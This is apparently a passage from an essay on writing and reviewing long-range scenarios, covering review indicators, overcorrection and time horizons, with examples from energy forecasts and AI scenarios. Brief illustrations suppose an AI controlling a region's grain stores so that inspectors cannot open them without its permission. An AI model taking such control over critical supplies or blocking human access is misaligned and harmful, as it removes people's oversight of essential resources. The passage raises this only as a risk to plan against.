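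The National Intelligence Council consulted widely outside government for its 2021 report on the world in 2040, partly to find its own blind spots. It is too early to say whether this improved the forecasts. Outside reviewers may have little influence if the sponsor has already decided what the exercise is about. Gaurav Gharde, who led the Tyndall Centre's study, argues in *UK energy experts call for wider range of plausible futures* that the people who develop scenarios and the institutions that support them are part of the systems they analyse. Gharde wants a broader range of organisations to commission scenarios.

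### Review dates and indicators

The old energy scenarios were less accurate for later years, so Trutnevyte and colleagues recommend revising scenarios repeatedly. At each review, the team should update the numbers and also ask whether it is still varying the right factors. The department that reused its 1995 grid in 2000 found that new numbers alone were not enough.

Reviewers need something definite to check. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check against the true figure of about 6.1 billion. Open Philanthropy adds that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check if the agency that measured the quantity stops measuring it.

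For the grain scenario, the team might set a review for December 2028 and ask two questions. Does one supplier's AI manage more than half of the region's stored grain? Can inspectors open every store without the AI's permission? The team should write down beforehand how each answer would change its estimate, or it may interpret any answer as support for the scenario. *AI 2027* has graded its predictions in a similar way.

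A review also needs someone to carry it out. In August 2025 ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, accused the group that wrote *Global Trends* of pushing a partisan agenda. It dropped the report due that year, saying the draft violated professional standards. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials said instead that the report was dropped because its section on climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels. If a team publishes its indicators in full, others can continue the reviews if it can't.

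### The risk of correcting too much

The present is often the best evidence available. Tetlock and colleagues picked countries and borders that seemed likely to change, yet 31 of the 40 border questions showed no change after 25 years. An author who had changed those borders to avoid being tied to 1997 would mostly have made the forecast worse.

Corrections can also be products of their time. The British government's Energy Review of 2002 was the first of the twelve exercises to vary how society is governed, a decade or so after privatisation had shown that governance mattered. Trutnevyte and colleagues suspect that its authors were reacting to that recent change. An AI team that adds a pandemic to every scenario after COVID-19, or a sudden breakthrough after ChatGPT, may likewise be reacting to the most recent surprise.

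A scenario with no details may be of no use to decision-makers. A government can't do much with a warning that some system may pursue a badly stated goal, but it can fit a manual lock if the warning says that an AI controls the gates of a grain store. McDowall and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers and civil servants about energy scenarios and models. None of the civil servants had read the research centre's 2013 scenario report, although its authors had written it to inform policymakers. The reviewers concluded that scenarios are more likely to influence policy if they address a specific decision.

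The vivid setting may also deserve the attention it gets. In the race example, that setting has only a tenth of the probability but nearly a third of the risk, because catastrophe is four times as likely there as elsewhere. A government that can afford to prepare for only one setting could reasonably choose that one, as long as it didn't assume that this dealt with the whole danger.

### Matching the correction to the time horizon

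How much of a scenario to change depends on how far ahead it looks and how quickly each element tends to change. If an element has the same chance c of changing each year, it is more likely than not to have changed after ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − c) years. The first figure below comes from the border forecasts, and the other two are invented.

| Element | Chance of change per year | Years until change is more likely than not |
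|---|---|---|
| A disputed border | 1% | 69 |
| A shared grain reserve | 3% | 23 |
| The company with the best AI | 30% | 2 |

A scenario set two years ahead should normally use real companies, governments and technologies. *AI 2027* reasonably focused on the United States and China. Replacing them with unnamed powers would have made its predictions harder to check without making them more likely to come true. Frequent reviews matter more than a large grid for a scenario this close to the present.

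In ten years, most states and borders will probably be the same, but the leading companies and their products may not be. For a scenario set that far ahead, the team should keep the elements that change slowly, use base rates to decide which others to question, and vary those across a grid of scenarios. For a scenario set thirty or more years ahead, it makes more sense to work backwards from the catastrophe and treat every name in the story as an example.

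These ranges are rough, and rapid progress in AI would shorten them for anything that AI affects. An element can need attention long before it is likely to change. If the whole catastrophe depends on one institution, for example, even a 10 per cent chance that the institution will disappear is a reason to write a version without it.
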